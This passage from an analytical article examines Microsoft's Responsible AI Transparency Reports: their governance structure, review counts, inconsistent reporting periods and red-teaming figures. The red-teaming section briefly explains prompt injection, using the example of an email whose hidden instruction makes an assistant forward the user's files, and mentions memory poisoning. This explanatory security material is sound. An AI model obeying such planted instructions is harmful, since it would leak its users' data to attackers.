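# Microsoft's Responsible AI Transparency Reports: what they disclose and what outsiders can check

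## Microsoft's pledge and the three reports

Microsoft's Responsible AI Transparency Reports are public accounts of how the company governs, tests and releases artificial intelligence. Microsoft writes them itself, under a promise it made in July 2023. It published the first, *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), in May 2024, the second in June 2025, and the third, *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), in September 2026. "Responsible AI" is Microsoft's name for its program to keep AI products in line with six values: transparency, accountability, fairness, inclusiveness, reliability and safety, and privacy and security. The reports describe the company's internal rules, give the number of reviews and tests, and describe how particular products reached release.

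### The promise of July 2023

On July 21, 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies agreed to do eight things:

- test their systems with internal and external red teams (people who attack a system to find its failures);
- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
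- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
- encourage outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities;
- develop ways for users to recognize AI-generated sound and images;
- report publicly on what their systems can and cannot do, and on appropriate and inappropriate uses;
- give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build advanced AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

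The commitment on public reporting requires a company to publish a report on each significant new model it releases to the public. It applies only to generative models that are more powerful overall than those already released. Each report should cover safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. The commitment does not include a yearly account of how the company runs its AI program.

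That yearly account is one of fourteen commitments Microsoft (2023) set out in a document dated July 19. Several resemble the White House commitments, including those on red teaming, cybersecurity and labels for AI-generated images. In others, Microsoft promised to support new public measures, such as a licensing regime for highly capable models and a national registry of high-risk AI systems. The document does not mark which commitments come from the White House list and which Microsoft added, so readers have to compare the two lists to tell.

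Item 10 closely matches the White House text on public reporting. Microsoft promised to document each foundation model (a large general model on which other products build) that it trains, covering capabilities and limitations, intended and unsupported uses, and summarized red-team results. For the OpenAI models it sells through its cloud, Microsoft would rely on OpenAI's "system cards". The annual report is a separate promise, item 13, and covers the company's whole program.

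This agrees with the foreword to the 2024 report, in which Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, and Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, called the pledge to publish annually a step that "reached beyond the White House Voluntary Commitments". They repeated the sentence in *Providing further transparency on our responsible AI efforts*, a post on the company's blog.

Press coverage did not always distinguish Microsoft's pledge from the White House agreement. In *Microsoft says it released 30 responsible AI tools in the past year*, Nguyen (2024) wrote in Quartz that the report was "part of Microsoft's commitments after signing a voluntary agreement with the White House". This is more imprecise than plainly false, since Microsoft made its pledge in the same week as the agreement. Microsoft has also conflated the two. Elsewhere in the 2024 report, it describes its plans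 for outside red teaming as "consistent with our White House Voluntary Commitments", but the endnote links to its own list of fourteen commitments.

Microsoft itself decided what goes into the annual report. In item 13, it promised to inform the public about its "policies, systems, progress, and performance" in managing AI. The specific terms are narrower, promising a report on how the company's governance systems work and develop, with case studies. The part on cybersecurity adds security measures and information "as appropriate". The document does not name a figure that Microsoft must publish, a period that it must cover or an outsider who must check the result. A report with no failure rates would meet the specific terms, though it would hardly fulfil the promise to inform the public about "performance".

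The White House commitments were also voluntary, so including the annual report among them would not have made it legally binding, but it would have given readers a short list of required contents. The documentation for individual models is the first place to check whether Microsoft has followed the White House text on public reporting. The annual report can be checked against the terms Microsoft set for itself.

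Microsoft argued in 2023 that transparency reports would help chart progress across the industry if other companies adopted them, but it proposed no common measures. It acknowledged this problem in *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the post that announced the third report: "We cannot meaningfully assess progress if every organization measures AI risks differently." Microsoft's own reports are also hard to compare from year to year if the company changes what it counts.

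### The three editions

| Edition | Published | Foreword or announcement | Period covered | Main parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | May 2024 | Foreword by Smith and Crampton | Mostly 2023, with some tools from early 2024 | Building generative AI applications; release decisions; support for customers; growth of the program |
| 2025 | June 2025 | Announcement by Teresa Hutson, a corporate vice president, and Crampton | Mostly 2024 | Building and deploying AI; support for customers and others; learning and change |
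| 2026 | September 2026 | Foreword by Crampton alone | Calendar 2025 for some figures, July 2025 to June 2026 for others | Trends; developing and releasing AI; Microsoft's own use of AI; work with outsiders; outlook |

The 2026 edition has 69 numbered pages, the last eight of them endnotes. Microsoft counts red-team exercises and reported incidents by calendar year, but release reviews over the twelve months to June 2026. Dividing the release-review total by either of the others would therefore compare different periods. The report also describes product launches as late as August 2026. The gap between editions has grown from thirteen months to fifteen, somewhat longer than "annual" implies.

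The reports have covered more as the program has grown. In 2024 Smith and Crampton described generative AI applications, which produce text, images or sound. In *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, Hutson and Crampton (2025) stressed two additions: tools for measuring risk in images, audio and video, and preparation for new laws such as the European Union's AI Act. Much of the 2026 report concerns agents, which carry out tasks in several steps by using other software. It also has a full section on how Microsoft uses AI inside its own business.

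The White House commitments appear twice in the opening pages of the 2024 report, in the foreword and in the passage on outside red teaming. Hutson and Crampton do not mention them in announcing the 2025 edition. The 2026 report does not refer to them in its text or endnotes, and so gives no item-by-item account of them. It cites other outside rules and standards, including the EU AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models, a California law on training data, and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The omission is not evidence that Microsoft has abandoned the 2023 commitments, and a later section examines whether it kept them.

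### Govern, map, measure and manage

In its 2024 and 2026 reports, Microsoft organized its account of risk work under the verbs govern, map, measure and manage. They come from the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The choice follows from item 4 of the 2023 document, in which Microsoft promised to implement the framework and to include its own attestation of alignment in contracts with customers.

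Governing means setting policies, assigning roles and requiring reviews for the rest of the work. Mapping means finding out what could go wrong. As Microsoft described it in 2024, a team starts with an impact assessment, adds privacy and security reviews, and brings in red teams to find risks that nobody had listed. Measuring means quantifying how often a failure occurs and how much a safeguard reduces it. Managing means applying safeguards, such as content filters, release to a small group of users first, monitoring, and a way to withdraw the product if problems arise.

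Suppose a team is building an assistant that summarizes documents. During mapping, the team might find that the assistant sometimes invents statements. It could then measure "groundedness", Microsoft's term for how well an answer agrees with the source material. After adding a safeguard, it could measure groundedness again. Teams are supposed to repeat the cycle during development and after release, because people use products in ways that testers didn't try.

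In the 2026 report, Microsoft added two headings of its own to the scheme, one for the decision to release a product and one for mapping, measuring and managing risks after release. The additions help, since a company can map and measure a risk thoroughly and still launch too early. But Microsoft defines managing as reducing risks "to an acceptable level" and gives no general figure for what is acceptable. A single figure probably wouldn't suit both an image generator and a health assistant, but the company could publish one for each product. Without such figures, outsiders can see the order of the steps but can't tell how strict they are.

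### The Standard, the Office and the Council

Microsoft sets out the scheme's rules in an internal document, the Responsible AI Standard. It wrote the first version in 2019 and revised it in 2022. In 2023 it added requirements for generative AI, and over the next two years it issued guidance on newer features such as memory that persists between conversations. It also wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework for dangerous capabilities in its most advanced models.

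The Office of Responsible AI is the central team that sets responsible AI policy. Its Sensitive Uses program gives extra review to projects whose foreseeable use or misuse could have a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's examples are a system that prioritizes access to healthcare, a workplace safety alert system, and computer vision in public places that could restrict the right of assembly. In 2025 the Office started an Emerging Technologies program, which gives teams early guidance on capabilities that formal policy may not yet cover.

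Senior leaders oversee the program through quarterly meetings of the Responsible AI Council, which Smith leads with Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. The council's members are corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and the business functions. Leaders in each division put policy changes into effect, with help from "responsible AI champions" inside the product groups. The program's leaders also meet regularly with the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee of Microsoft's board of directors.

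This is a conventional corporate structure. Its advantage is that people with power over products sit on the body that oversees the rules, but this also means that product and sales executives help oversee limits on their own divisions. The board committee is the part of the structure furthest from daily business. Microsoft reports that its leaders talk to the committee but does not say what the directors have asked for or changed.

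### The redesign of 2026

The main change in the third edition is a rebuilt Standard. Microsoft says it rebuilt the Standard because AI products no longer consist of one model with one purpose. An application may combine several models with outside tools and data, and agents take actions that nobody specified in advance, so assessing one model once misses much of the risk. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams worked on the new version, and the company analyzed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws to test whether its structure would suit them.

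The new Standard has two chapters. The Developer Chapter governs what Microsoft builds, including custom systems for particular customers, and distinguishes between AI models, the platform services that customers build on, and finished applications. Each layer has core requirements that always apply. The first is to "know" the technology, which means working out whether its capabilities or likely uses call for additional assessment. Scenario requirements apply only in certain cases, such as when a team works on a frontier model, an agent or a product for open-ended personal conversation.

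The scenario requirements for conversation, set out in a new Sensitive Interactions Policy, apply to teams whose products hold open-ended conversations and remember users across sessions. These teams must use techniques that prevent humanlike behavior by the system and set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger safeguards for young people. The rules presumably wouldn't apply to a team building a tool that only sorts invoices.

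The Deployer Chapter extends the Standard for the first time to AI applications that other companies developed and Microsoft deploys, either for its employees or for the public through its own websites and products. A team must first assess the application and the developer's documentation. If the intended use falls into a restricted category, the team cannot deploy the application, and a Sensitive Use goes to further review. The team then evaluates the risks of its particular use, adds safeguards where needed, and records the remaining risk and its reasons for proceeding. After launch, it must monitor the application, keep an incident response plan, and tell users about the application's limits.

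Microsoft has not yet shown the Deployer Chapter in use. The deployment section of its 2026 report contains four case studies, all of Microsoft's own technology, such as its coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Microsoft acknowledges that the Deployer Chapter currently applies only to third-party applications and that these examples fall under the Developer Chapter. The case studies illustrate similar practices, but they cannot show whether Microsoft has ever rejected another company's product under the new rules.

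The split between core and scenario requirements should let Microsoft respond to a new kind of product without rewriting the whole Standard, which it plans to update regularly. But if the requirements change between editions, a product that passed review in 2024 and one that passed in 2026 may have met very different tests. Microsoft published the general requirements of the 2022 Standard. The 2026 report describes the new Standard's structure and some of its contents but neither prints the full text nor links to it, so readers of the report cannot compare the two versions themselves.

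### Process figures and outcome figures

Most numbers in a report like this are either process figures, which count activity such as reviews held or staff trained, or outcome figures, which measure results such as releases refused, failure rates found or harms prevented.

Suppose a company reviews 100 products before launch and blocks four of them. The 100 is a process figure and the four is an outcome figure. If the company publishes only the 100, readers know how many products it reviewed but not whether it blocked any. Process figures still have some use, because a company that held no reviews could not have caught problems through them, and a sudden fall in the count would be a reason to ask questions.

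Outcome figures also need interpretation. Zero refusals might mean that reviewers approve everything without much scrutiny, or that teams fix problems early because they expect a strict review. To tell which, a reader would need to know what the reviewers found and what the teams changed before launch.

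## Figures on staff, training and release reviews

Nearly all the governance figures Microsoft publishes are process figures. They count the people who work on responsible AI, the employees who finish training, the tools and documents provided to customers, and the products reviewed before release. In 2024 Microsoft gave a headcount but no total for release reviews. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) has the first such total, but its governance chapter has no headcount. In 2026 Microsoft gave a new review total, for a twelve-month period starting in July instead of January.

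| Figure | Microsoft (2024) | Microsoft (2025) | Microsoft (2026) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People working on responsible AI | 350 to over 400 in late 2023 | None in governance chapter | None in governance chapter | Dropped there |
| Responsible AI Champions | Over 140 | None in governance chapter | None in governance chapter | Dropped there |
| Employees who finished ethics training | 99% by December 31, 2023 | 99% by January 22, 2025 | 99%, no date | Kept |
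| Tools for customers | 30, with over 100 features | 30, with over 155 features | Described as expanding | Comparable for 2024 and 2025 |
| Product documentation | 33 Transparency Notes since 2019 | 40 Transparency Notes since 2019 | 20 application and platform cards since January 2026 | Redefined |
| Generative AI cases in pre-release review | No total in release chapter | Over 1,300 in 2024 | Nearly 2,500, July 2025 to June 2026 | Added in 2025; period changed |
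| Sensitive Use cases | 300 in 2023 | No total in release chapter | Over 450, July 2025 to June 2026 | Missing in 2025; period changed |
| Sensitive Use submissions since 2019 | Over 900 | No total in release chapter | Over 1,900 | Missing in 2025 |
| Generative AI share of Sensitive Use cases | Nearly 70% | 77% | None in release section | Replaced by a share for agentic AI |

Training completion is the only figure that appears in all three reports in nearly the same form.

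### Staff and training

Microsoft's responsible AI community grew from 350 people to over 400 in the second half of 2023. The company put the rise at 16.6%, which implies about 408 people. More than half of them worked on responsible AI full-time. The community included over 140 Responsible AI Champions, more than 50 of whom had joined in 2023. Microsoft had also added full-time staff for central infrastructure, red teaming and checks on launch readiness, but it did not say how many people did each job.

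The governance chapters of the next two reports describe this community but don't give its size. Part of the reason may be that the community can be defined in more than one way. By 2025 Microsoft distinguished the Responsible AI Governance Community, made up of the Office of Responsible AI and a network of leaders and champions in the divisions, from a wider responsible AI community that also included researchers, engineers and the AI Red Team. Microsoft would have to explain which group a new headcount covered, which it could do in one sentence.

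The lack of a headcount matters more as the workload grows. Microsoft took in nearly twice as many generative AI cases in the year to June 2026 as in 2024. Readers can't tell whether the number of reviewers also rose, stayed level or fell.

The 99% figure for training is the completion rate for a company-wide business ethics course, now called Trust Code, which has a part on responsible AI. Microsoft described the course as compulsory in its 2024 and 2025 reports, so the rate mostly shows that the company enforces the requirement. The rate can hardly rise further, but a drop would be informative. Microsoft gives no test results with the figure, so it doesn't show how much employees learned.

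Microsoft also reports attendance at more specialized training, but for different programs in different years. In 2024, according to Microsoft, seven sessions on responsible AI in an internal learning series had 6,798 attendees, or about 970 each. Between January 2026 and the third report, a program for staff in machine learning and data science held over 45 sessions related to responsible AI, with more than 4,000 attendees, or roughly 90 each. Because these are separate programs, the lower attendance per session doesn't show that interest fell, and people may well learn more in a smaller group. Both totals may count the same person several times.

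The most useful training figure in the 2026 report is probably that more than 3,000 engineers attended workshops on threat modeling for AI agents. This means working out in advance how an attacker could misuse an agent's tools, permissions or memory. Microsoft has built this method into the Responsible AI Standard, so the workshops prepared engineers for something their teams now have to do. Microsoft doesn't say how many engineers work on agents, so it is hard to judge whether 3,000 is most of them or a small part.

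### Tools and documents for customers

Microsoft also counts the software tools it offers customers for managing AI risks, such as filters for harmful content and programs that simulate attacks on an application. It reported 30 tools in both 2024 and 2025. The number of features in them rose from over 100 to over 155, and Microsoft released 42 of those features in 2024. These figures are consistent, since subtracting 42 from 155 leaves 113 features from earlier years, which matches the earlier count of over 100.

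The number of tools stayed level while the number of features rose by about half, so apparent growth depends on which is counted. Microsoft reports both totals but doesn't define "tool" or "feature", so a new filter could count as a new tool or as a feature of an existing one.

The 30 tools are probably a running total. Quartz's headline for Nguyen's article placed all 30 releases "in the past year", but Microsoft did not give a period for the number. Microsoft's timeline of the program includes an open-source error-analysis tool it released in 2020.

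Neither total shows whether customers use the tools. Microsoft's figures for a few open-source tools come closer to measuring use. PyRIT, its program for automated red teaming, had 1,100 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub at the time of the 2024 report and over 2,500 a year later. Users star a project to bookmark it or show approval, so stars indicate interest more than regular use.

The first two reports count Transparency Notes, which are documents that describe what a platform service can do, where it fails and what Microsoft intends it for. The total rose from 33 in the first report to 40 in the second. Notes cover only the services on which customers build their own AI applications. Since 2023 Microsoft has instead required published FAQs for finished products such as its Copilots, and the total does not include these FAQs.

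In 2026 Microsoft counted 20 "application and platform cards", published on new templates since January. This count is not directly comparable with the earlier 40 notes, which accumulated over about six years and covered only platform services. The 20 cards appeared within months and cover finished applications as well. They also set out what customers should do to use a product safely. When it presented the cards, Microsoft did not explain how many replaced older notes, so adding the two numbers could count some products twice.

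All these documentation counts omit the total number of products that needed documentation. Twenty cards would cover 80% of that total if 25 Microsoft products needed one, but only 10% if 200 did.

### How a product enters pre-release review

Pre-release review applies to generative AI. Microsoft has described the procedure a little differently in each report, but the main steps are these:

1. The product team assesses the risks, tests the product and adds safeguards.
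2. The team records this work. Since 2024 it has had an internal workflow tool that brings together the requirements of the Responsible AI Standard. Champions help teams prepare.
3. Experts from the responsible AI community examine the evaluations and safeguards. They can recommend further work or require it.
4. If the experts find gaps, they go through the problems with the product team and its leaders and agree on further safeguards and next steps.
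5. The team releases the product, often to a small group first.

In 2024 Microsoft called the people at the third step "senior experts" and described the process as oversight by senior leadership. A year later it referred to "experts across the Responsible AI community". Microsoft may have widened the pool of reviewers to handle more cases, or only changed the wording.

The main change described in the 2026 report is that the process now starts with a member of the product team answering a small set of factual questions. Software uses the answers to place the product in a risk category and sends the team to the matching set of requirements. Microsoft also rewrote the rules for these categories and added quality checks on the results. It wants to help employees who aren't experts and to fit the requirements to each launch.

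Microsoft does not include the questions in the report. Suppose a team has built an assistant that drafts replies to customer complaints. The team might have to say whether the assistant keeps information about customers between conversations, whether it can send a reply without approval, and whether children are likely to use it. If all the answers are no, the team might get a fairly short list of requirements. If the assistant can send replies by itself, the list would probably include the requirements for agents.

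Before the European Union's ban on certain AI practices took effect in February 2025, Microsoft sent its engineering teams questions designed to detect banned uses, such as social scoring. Experts read the answers and followed up where something was unclear. Microsoft then kept the questions in the workflow tool for new products.

There is a good argument for automatic routing. Reviewers can't give equal attention to nearly 2,500 cases a year, or about ten every working day, and a small update to a writing tool shouldn't need the same tests as a new health assistant. Factual questions, such as whether a product has memory, also leave a team less room to persuade itself that the product is low-risk.

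However, the outcome now depends heavily on what the team enters. A team that misunderstands a question or is in a hurry to launch could end up with requirements that are too light, and the experts might then see less of the product. The quality checks are meant to catch this, but Microsoft doesn't say how many cases it checked or how many it moved to another category. It also doesn't break down the 2,500 cases by risk category, so readers can't tell how many an expert examined closely.

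### How Microsoft handles a Sensitive Use case

Microsoft set up the Sensitive Uses program in 2017, before pre-release review for generative AI existed, and it covers AI of every kind. Employees must report any project that meets one of its criteria on life opportunities, injury or human rights. The criteria also cover foreseeable misuse, so a team can't avoid reporting a project by citing its intended purpose.

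Microsoft described the steps in its account of Copilot for Security, a tool that helps analysts investigate cyberattacks. While working on its impact assessment, the product team noticed, with help from a champion, that the project might meet the Sensitive Uses criteria. It submitted the project early in development, and the Sensitive Uses team confirmed that it did. Together they identified the main risks, including that analysts could come across offensive content or malicious code in the material they examine. Hiding this content would make the tool less useful for security work, so they decided the tool should show it when an analyst asks. Specialists checked the plan, and the product team dealt with new problems weekly during the phased release.

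A review ends with requirements written for the project, which Microsoft says often go beyond the Standard's general rules. Cases with an especially high impact also go to the Sensitive Uses Panel, a group from research, policy and engineering with expertise in human rights, social science, privacy and security. Microsoft presents the panel as a source of expertise but doesn't explain whether it can stop a project, or who makes the final decision if a product team objects to a requirement.

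The reviewers look for different things in different fields. Health projects often meet two of the criteria, since they can affect both a person's access to care and their physical safety. For these, the reviewers ask how the team will measure accuracy before and after launch, and how it will keep users from relying too much on the output. For AI in scientific research, they usually work out in detail how someone could misuse the results, and the team bases its safeguards on that.

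The reviews also find problems that many products share. In 2023 the Sensitive Uses team found that chatbots sometimes gave realistic but false answers about people when a question went beyond their source material. Microsoft gave the example of a workplace benefits chatbot, which shouldn't answer a question about an employee's performance because it has no information on the subject. The remedies included writing instructions that limit which questions a chatbot answers and keeping private data separate.

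### What the review totals count

The 2026 report gives the same total of nearly 2,500 in four places, with different wording each time:

- The key takeaways list "nearly 2,500 generative AI product and feature reviews".
- In the chapter on trends, Microsoft "conducted pre-release reviews" for that many "features or products".
- In the summary of risk management, it "assessed nearly 2,500 generative AI releases".
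- In the section on release decisions, teams "submitted" nearly 2,500 cases "to receive guidance from experts".

These descriptions could all be true if Microsoft finished every case that teams submitted in the period. But some cases submitted in June 2026 may still have been open when the period ended, and teams may have withdrawn others before anyone assessed them. Taken literally, the word "releases" would also mean that all 2,500 cases ended in a launch and Microsoft stopped none of them, but Microsoft probably used the word loosely. The description in the section on release decisions is the most cautious, and it matches the 2025 report, which also counted submitted cases.

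One product could produce several cases in a year. In 2024 many cases came from teams that were replacing the model inside an existing application, adding images or sound, or supporting more languages. If Microsoft updates its products more often, the total will rise even if the number of products stays the same.

The 30% figure for agentic AI has a similar problem, because Microsoft applies it to two different totals. In the chapter on trends, Microsoft reports that "over 30%" of Sensitive Use cases involved agents. In the summary of risk management, it gives 30% as agentic AI's share of all the generative AI releases it assessed. Thirty percent of 450 cases is 135, while 30% of 2,500 releases is 750.

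The figure is better supported as a share of Sensitive Use cases than as a share of all releases. The section on release decisions has the most detailed version, and there Microsoft applies the figure to Sensitive Uses and defines it as cases on agents that operate a computer, other "agentic AI experiences", or autonomy in office work. The two shares could be about the same, but the share of all releases may be a mistake in the summary, and readers shouldn't rely on it unless Microsoft confirms it.

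The Sensitive Use totals also mix submissions with reviews. In 2026 Microsoft describes the same 450 both as cases that teams submitted and as reviews that it supported. But in the Copilot for Security case, the Sensitive Uses team first had to confirm that the project qualified, so presumably some submissions don't. If the team turned away any of the 450 at that step, it did fewer than 450 full reviews.

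Nearly 30% of the 450 cases were custom systems for particular customers. Of these, nearly 21% (only about 28 cases) concerned healthcare and life sciences, and 10% (about 14) concerned financial services. The 2025 report says that health and life sciences produced more Sensitive Use cases than any other field, but that statement covers all cases and includes no figure, so these percentages can't be compared with it.

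The share of Sensitive Use cases that involved generative AI rose from nearly 70% in 2023 to 77% in 2024. In 2026 Microsoft instead gave the share that involved agents, which was 30%. This change makes some sense, because once most cases involve generative AI, readers learn little from the earlier share about what is new. But agents are only part of generative AI, so the 30% doesn't continue the earlier series. The two review totals also shouldn't be added together, because a generative AI product with a sensitive use may well appear in both.

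### The months between the counts

The generative AI total rose from over 1,300 to nearly 2,500, or by about 92%. The two figures come from consecutive annual reports, but they represent more than one year's growth. The 2025 report covers January to December 2024, and the 2026 report covers July 2025 to June 2026, so the midpoints of the two periods are 18 months apart. At a steady rate over that time, the rise works out at about 55% a year.

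Neither count covers the first half of 2025. The 2025 report came out in June 2025, so it could not have covered those six months in full, but the 2026 report could have. Microsoft has not given a running total of generative AI cases in its accounts of release decisions, so readers can only estimate the missing number from the periods before and after. Teams submitted about 108 cases a month in 2024 and about 208 a month in the later period. If the monthly rate in the first half of 2025 was between those two figures, teams submitted between about 650 and 1,250 cases in those six months. With steady growth, the total would be about 950.

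For Sensitive Uses the running totals allow a better estimate:

- By the 2024 report, Microsoft had received over 900 submissions since 2019.
- By June 2026, Microsoft had processed over 1,900.
- The difference is about 1,000 submissions.
- The annual count for July 2025 to June 2026 accounts for about 450 of them.
- That leaves about 550 that appear in no annual count.

If the total of 900 runs to the end of 2023, these 550 submissions arrived between January 2024 and June 2025. That is about 31 a month, which fits a steady rise from 25 a month in 2023 to 38 a month in the latest period. About 350 to 370 of the submissions would be from 2024 and the other 180 to 200 from the first half of 2025. The 77% share in the 2025 report would then mean roughly 280 generative AI cases, compared with about 210 in 2023.

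The estimate is rough because Microsoft rounds its totals. If it rounded each one down to the nearest 50, the true number could be from about 450 to 600. The 900 may also include a few months of 2024, since the report came out that May. In that case, the 550 submissions arrived over a shorter time and the monthly rate was higher.

A year that ends in June lets a report published in September use fresher figures, and it matches Microsoft's financial year. Nothing here suggests that Microsoft chose the new period to hide something, but it could have closed the gap with one line giving the figures for the first half of 2025. Because Microsoft has used different periods for the same kind of count, the next report will be the first to allow a direct year-to-year comparison, if the company keeps the July start.

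### Workload and decisions

Even with these problems, the totals are useful because they show that the review program is large and busy. Without them, outsiders wouldn't know whether Microsoft handled 20 cases a year or 2,000. Sensitive Use cases also rose from 300 in 2023 to over 450 in the latest period, and a large part of the work now involves agents. This gives outsiders some indication of where risky uses of AI are growing inside a big software company.

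The totals do not show how closely anyone looked at a case. Microsoft presents both under the heading of "increasing rigor and efficiency" in its reviews, but a rise in cases isn't evidence of rigor, because a company could process twice as many by spending half as long on each. A rise might be evidence of efficiency if the number of reviewers grew more slowly than the number of cases, but Microsoft doesn't say how many reviewers it has.

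Only the outcomes of the reviews could show that they were rigorous. Microsoft does not say in any of its three accounts of release decisions how many cases it refused, delayed or changed. It comes closest in the 2025 report, where it says that Sensitive Use reviews "often" end in requirements beyond the general rules, which could mean a third of cases or nearly all of them.

Microsoft gives examples of reviews that led to requirements. The Sensitive Uses team set conditions for Smart Impression, a tool that drafts part of a radiologist's report, and the product team responded with several safeguards, including one that keeps a draft out of the patient's record until the radiologist has approved it. So the process can affect a product's design. But Microsoft chose the examples, and the products in them all reached at least a limited release, so the examples don't show how the process handles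 a product that shouldn't be released.

Microsoft's rules bar it from deploying an application for a use that the Standard restricts, and the team behind one of its web agents halts deployment if the agent falls short in automated tests. Microsoft does not say how often either rule has stopped a deployment.

Microsoft probably has much of the data it would need. In September 2024 it introduced an internal dashboard that tracks which teams use the workflow tool and which requirements they have completed. The tooling described in 2026 also combines risk assessments, test results and incident data so that leaders can follow compliance across the company.

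Microsoft might hesitate to publish its review results because some cases involve confidential work for customers, though a total would not identify any of them. A more serious concern is that a low number of refusals could make an effective program look weak if teams fix most problems before a formal decision.

Microsoft could deal with this by sorting the 450 Sensitive Use cases into five groups: approved as submitted, approved with extra requirements, still open, withdrawn by the team, and refused. The number approved with extra requirements would be useful even alone, because it would replace the word "often" with a figure readers could follow from year to year.

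## Figures on red teaming and outside testing

Much of the evidence Microsoft's reviewers use to judge a product comes from red teaming and automated measurement. The main figure Microsoft publishes about this work is the yearly number of AI Red Team "operations", which rose from 67 in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025. This figure measures how much testing the team did, and Microsoft does not publish a total of the failures found alongside it.

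### Red teaming a model and red teaming an application

Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, as a group separate from the teams that build products. It works at two levels.

When the team red teams a model, it attacks the model in isolation to learn what the model can do, where its limits lie and how people could misuse it. Microsoft uses the results to design the filters and tests on its cloud platform, and sometimes to improve the next version of the model.

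When the team red teams an application, it attacks the whole product, including the safeguards around the model. For example, if an assistant reads a user's email, an attacker could send a message with a hidden instruction to forward the user's files. The model might perform well in tests by itself and still obey this instruction, because the weakness comes from connecting it to an inbox that receives strangers' messages. An application can also be safer than its model if a filter blocks the model's harmful output. A good result for a model therefore doesn't show whether the products built on it are safe.

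By 2024 the team was looking for harms to people who use a product in good faith, such as stereotyped answers, as well as security problems. That year it tested systems that turn text into video or audio, and added singing and emotional speech to the prompts it uses to get around safeguards. Its more recent work includes work on "memory poisoning", in which an attacker makes an assistant remember something false.

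Product teams also do their own red teaming with tools and guidance from the central team. Microsoft says it uses the central team for its highest-risk systems and models.

### How systematic measurement differs

One successful attack is enough to show that a failure is possible. It doesn't show how common the failure is, so Microsoft also uses what it calls systematic measurement. Microsoft described the automated version in 2025:

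1. An AI model plays the part of a hostile user and holds many conversations with the product.
2. The product's replies form a test dataset.
3. Another AI model, the evaluator, marks the harmful replies, following rules that human experts wrote. Microsoft compares these marks with human ones and improves the evaluator where needed.
4. The system calculates what share of the dataset is harmful.

Say a red teamer finds that a health chatbot recommends a dangerous dose when the user claims to be a nurse. The product team could then run 1,000 simulated conversations of this kind. If 30 end in dangerous advice, the failure rate is 3%. If only five do after the team adds a safeguard and repeats the test, the rate falls to 0.5%. Both rates apply to simulated users who are trying to cause trouble, so neither estimates how often ordinary users would get bad advice.

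Measurement and red teaming depend on each other. Measurement works only for failures that someone has already defined, and red teaming helps find new ones. When Microsoft developed its Phi family of small language models, for example, red teamers concentrated on new abilities and risks that the automated tests and public benchmarks didn't cover.

Tests can also lag behind new kinds of products. Microsoft extended its tests to audio by transcribing speech and analyzing the text. Reusing existing tests was sensible, but a transcript doesn't preserve tone of voice, so the tests could miss harmless words spoken in an abusive way.

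Since then Microsoft has added benchmarks for biology research, agents, AI companionship and fair representation of people, among other subjects. It has also partly automated turning a description of a risk into a test. The chapter on measurement lists these additions but gives no scores.

### What "1.5x" means

The red teaming section of Microsoft's 2024 report doesn't include the number of operations. The 2025 report has the first count, 67 operations during 2024. In 2026 Microsoft reported more than 100 operations during 2025 and said that testing had "increased 1.5x" from the year before.

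This phrase has two possible meanings. If the new total is 1.5 times the old total of 67, it is about 100 operations. If Microsoft increased the old total by 1.5 times itself, the new total is about 168. The first reading fits "more than 100" almost exactly, so the number of operations rose by about 50%. If Microsoft rounded the multiple to one decimal place, the true total was between 101 and 103. A reader needs the 2025 report to work this out, because Microsoft did not repeat the figure of 67 in 2026.

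Microsoft's 2025 report points readers to a white paper by its AI Red Team, *Lessons learned from red teaming 100 generative AI products*, which draws on several years of work. The 100 in the title is the number of products and is unrelated to the 100 operations of 2025.

The larger problem is that Microsoft does not define "operation." It could be two days spent on one new feature or two months on a large model. In 2024 the team also carried out "research operations" to study how to attack AI agents, and Microsoft does not say whether the 67 operations include them.

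Without a definition of "operation", a rise in operations might not mean a rise in testing. The 67 operations in 2024 would have taken 201 weeks of work if each had lasted three weeks, while a hypothetical 100 operations in 2025 would have taken 200 weeks at two weeks each. Microsoft could rule this out by also reporting the total number of working days.

I still expect the team did more testing in 2025, since Microsoft released more AI products and the count rose by half. But this is a guess, and the count alone isn't enough to confirm it.

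### The claim about "every" model

In 2025 Microsoft said the 67 operations covered every "flagship" model it added to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells OpenAI's models, and every Phi model it released. This claim is more useful than the count. In its key takeaways, Microsoft made the same claim about pre-deployment review and red teaming together.

The word "every" ties the operations to a definite group of releases, so one model that Microsoft released without red teaming would disprove the claim. An outsider could list the Phi models of 2024, starting with Phi-3 in April and Phi-3.5 in August, and look for red teaming in their technical reports.

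The claim is weaker for OpenAI's models because Microsoft doesn't define "flagship", so a smaller or cheaper model might not qualify. Microsoft says the operations also covered Copilots, but it doesn't say they covered every Copilot.

Microsoft did not repeat the claim in 2026. It now describes the AI Red Team's subject as "novel, high-impact technologies and risk scenarios", which doesn't commit the team to testing every system in any category. Microsoft says the team helped assess Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out office tasks. In its short account of MAI-Thinking-1, its own general-purpose reasoning model, the company lists the main risks but doesn't say whether the team tested the model.

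The omission may have an innocent explanation. By 2026 Microsoft was also releasing models under the MAI name, so the old sentence about Phi and OpenAI would have left out some of its most important models. But Microsoft could have added them. Readers of the 2026 report know that the team did more operations than before, but they no longer know of any group in which it tested every model.

### Why 100 operations out of 2,500 cases is not 4% coverage

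The ratio of red teaming operations to generative AI cases in pre-release review is not a reliable measure of whether red teaming kept up with releases. With about 100 operations and nearly 2,500 cases, the ratio is about 4%, compared with about 5.2% for 2024.

Most of this apparent fall is because the two later figures cover different twelve-month periods. If cases grew steadily between the two periods Microsoft reported, there were about 2,000 to 2,100 in calendar year 2025.

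| Comparison | Operations | Generative AI cases | Operations as a share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
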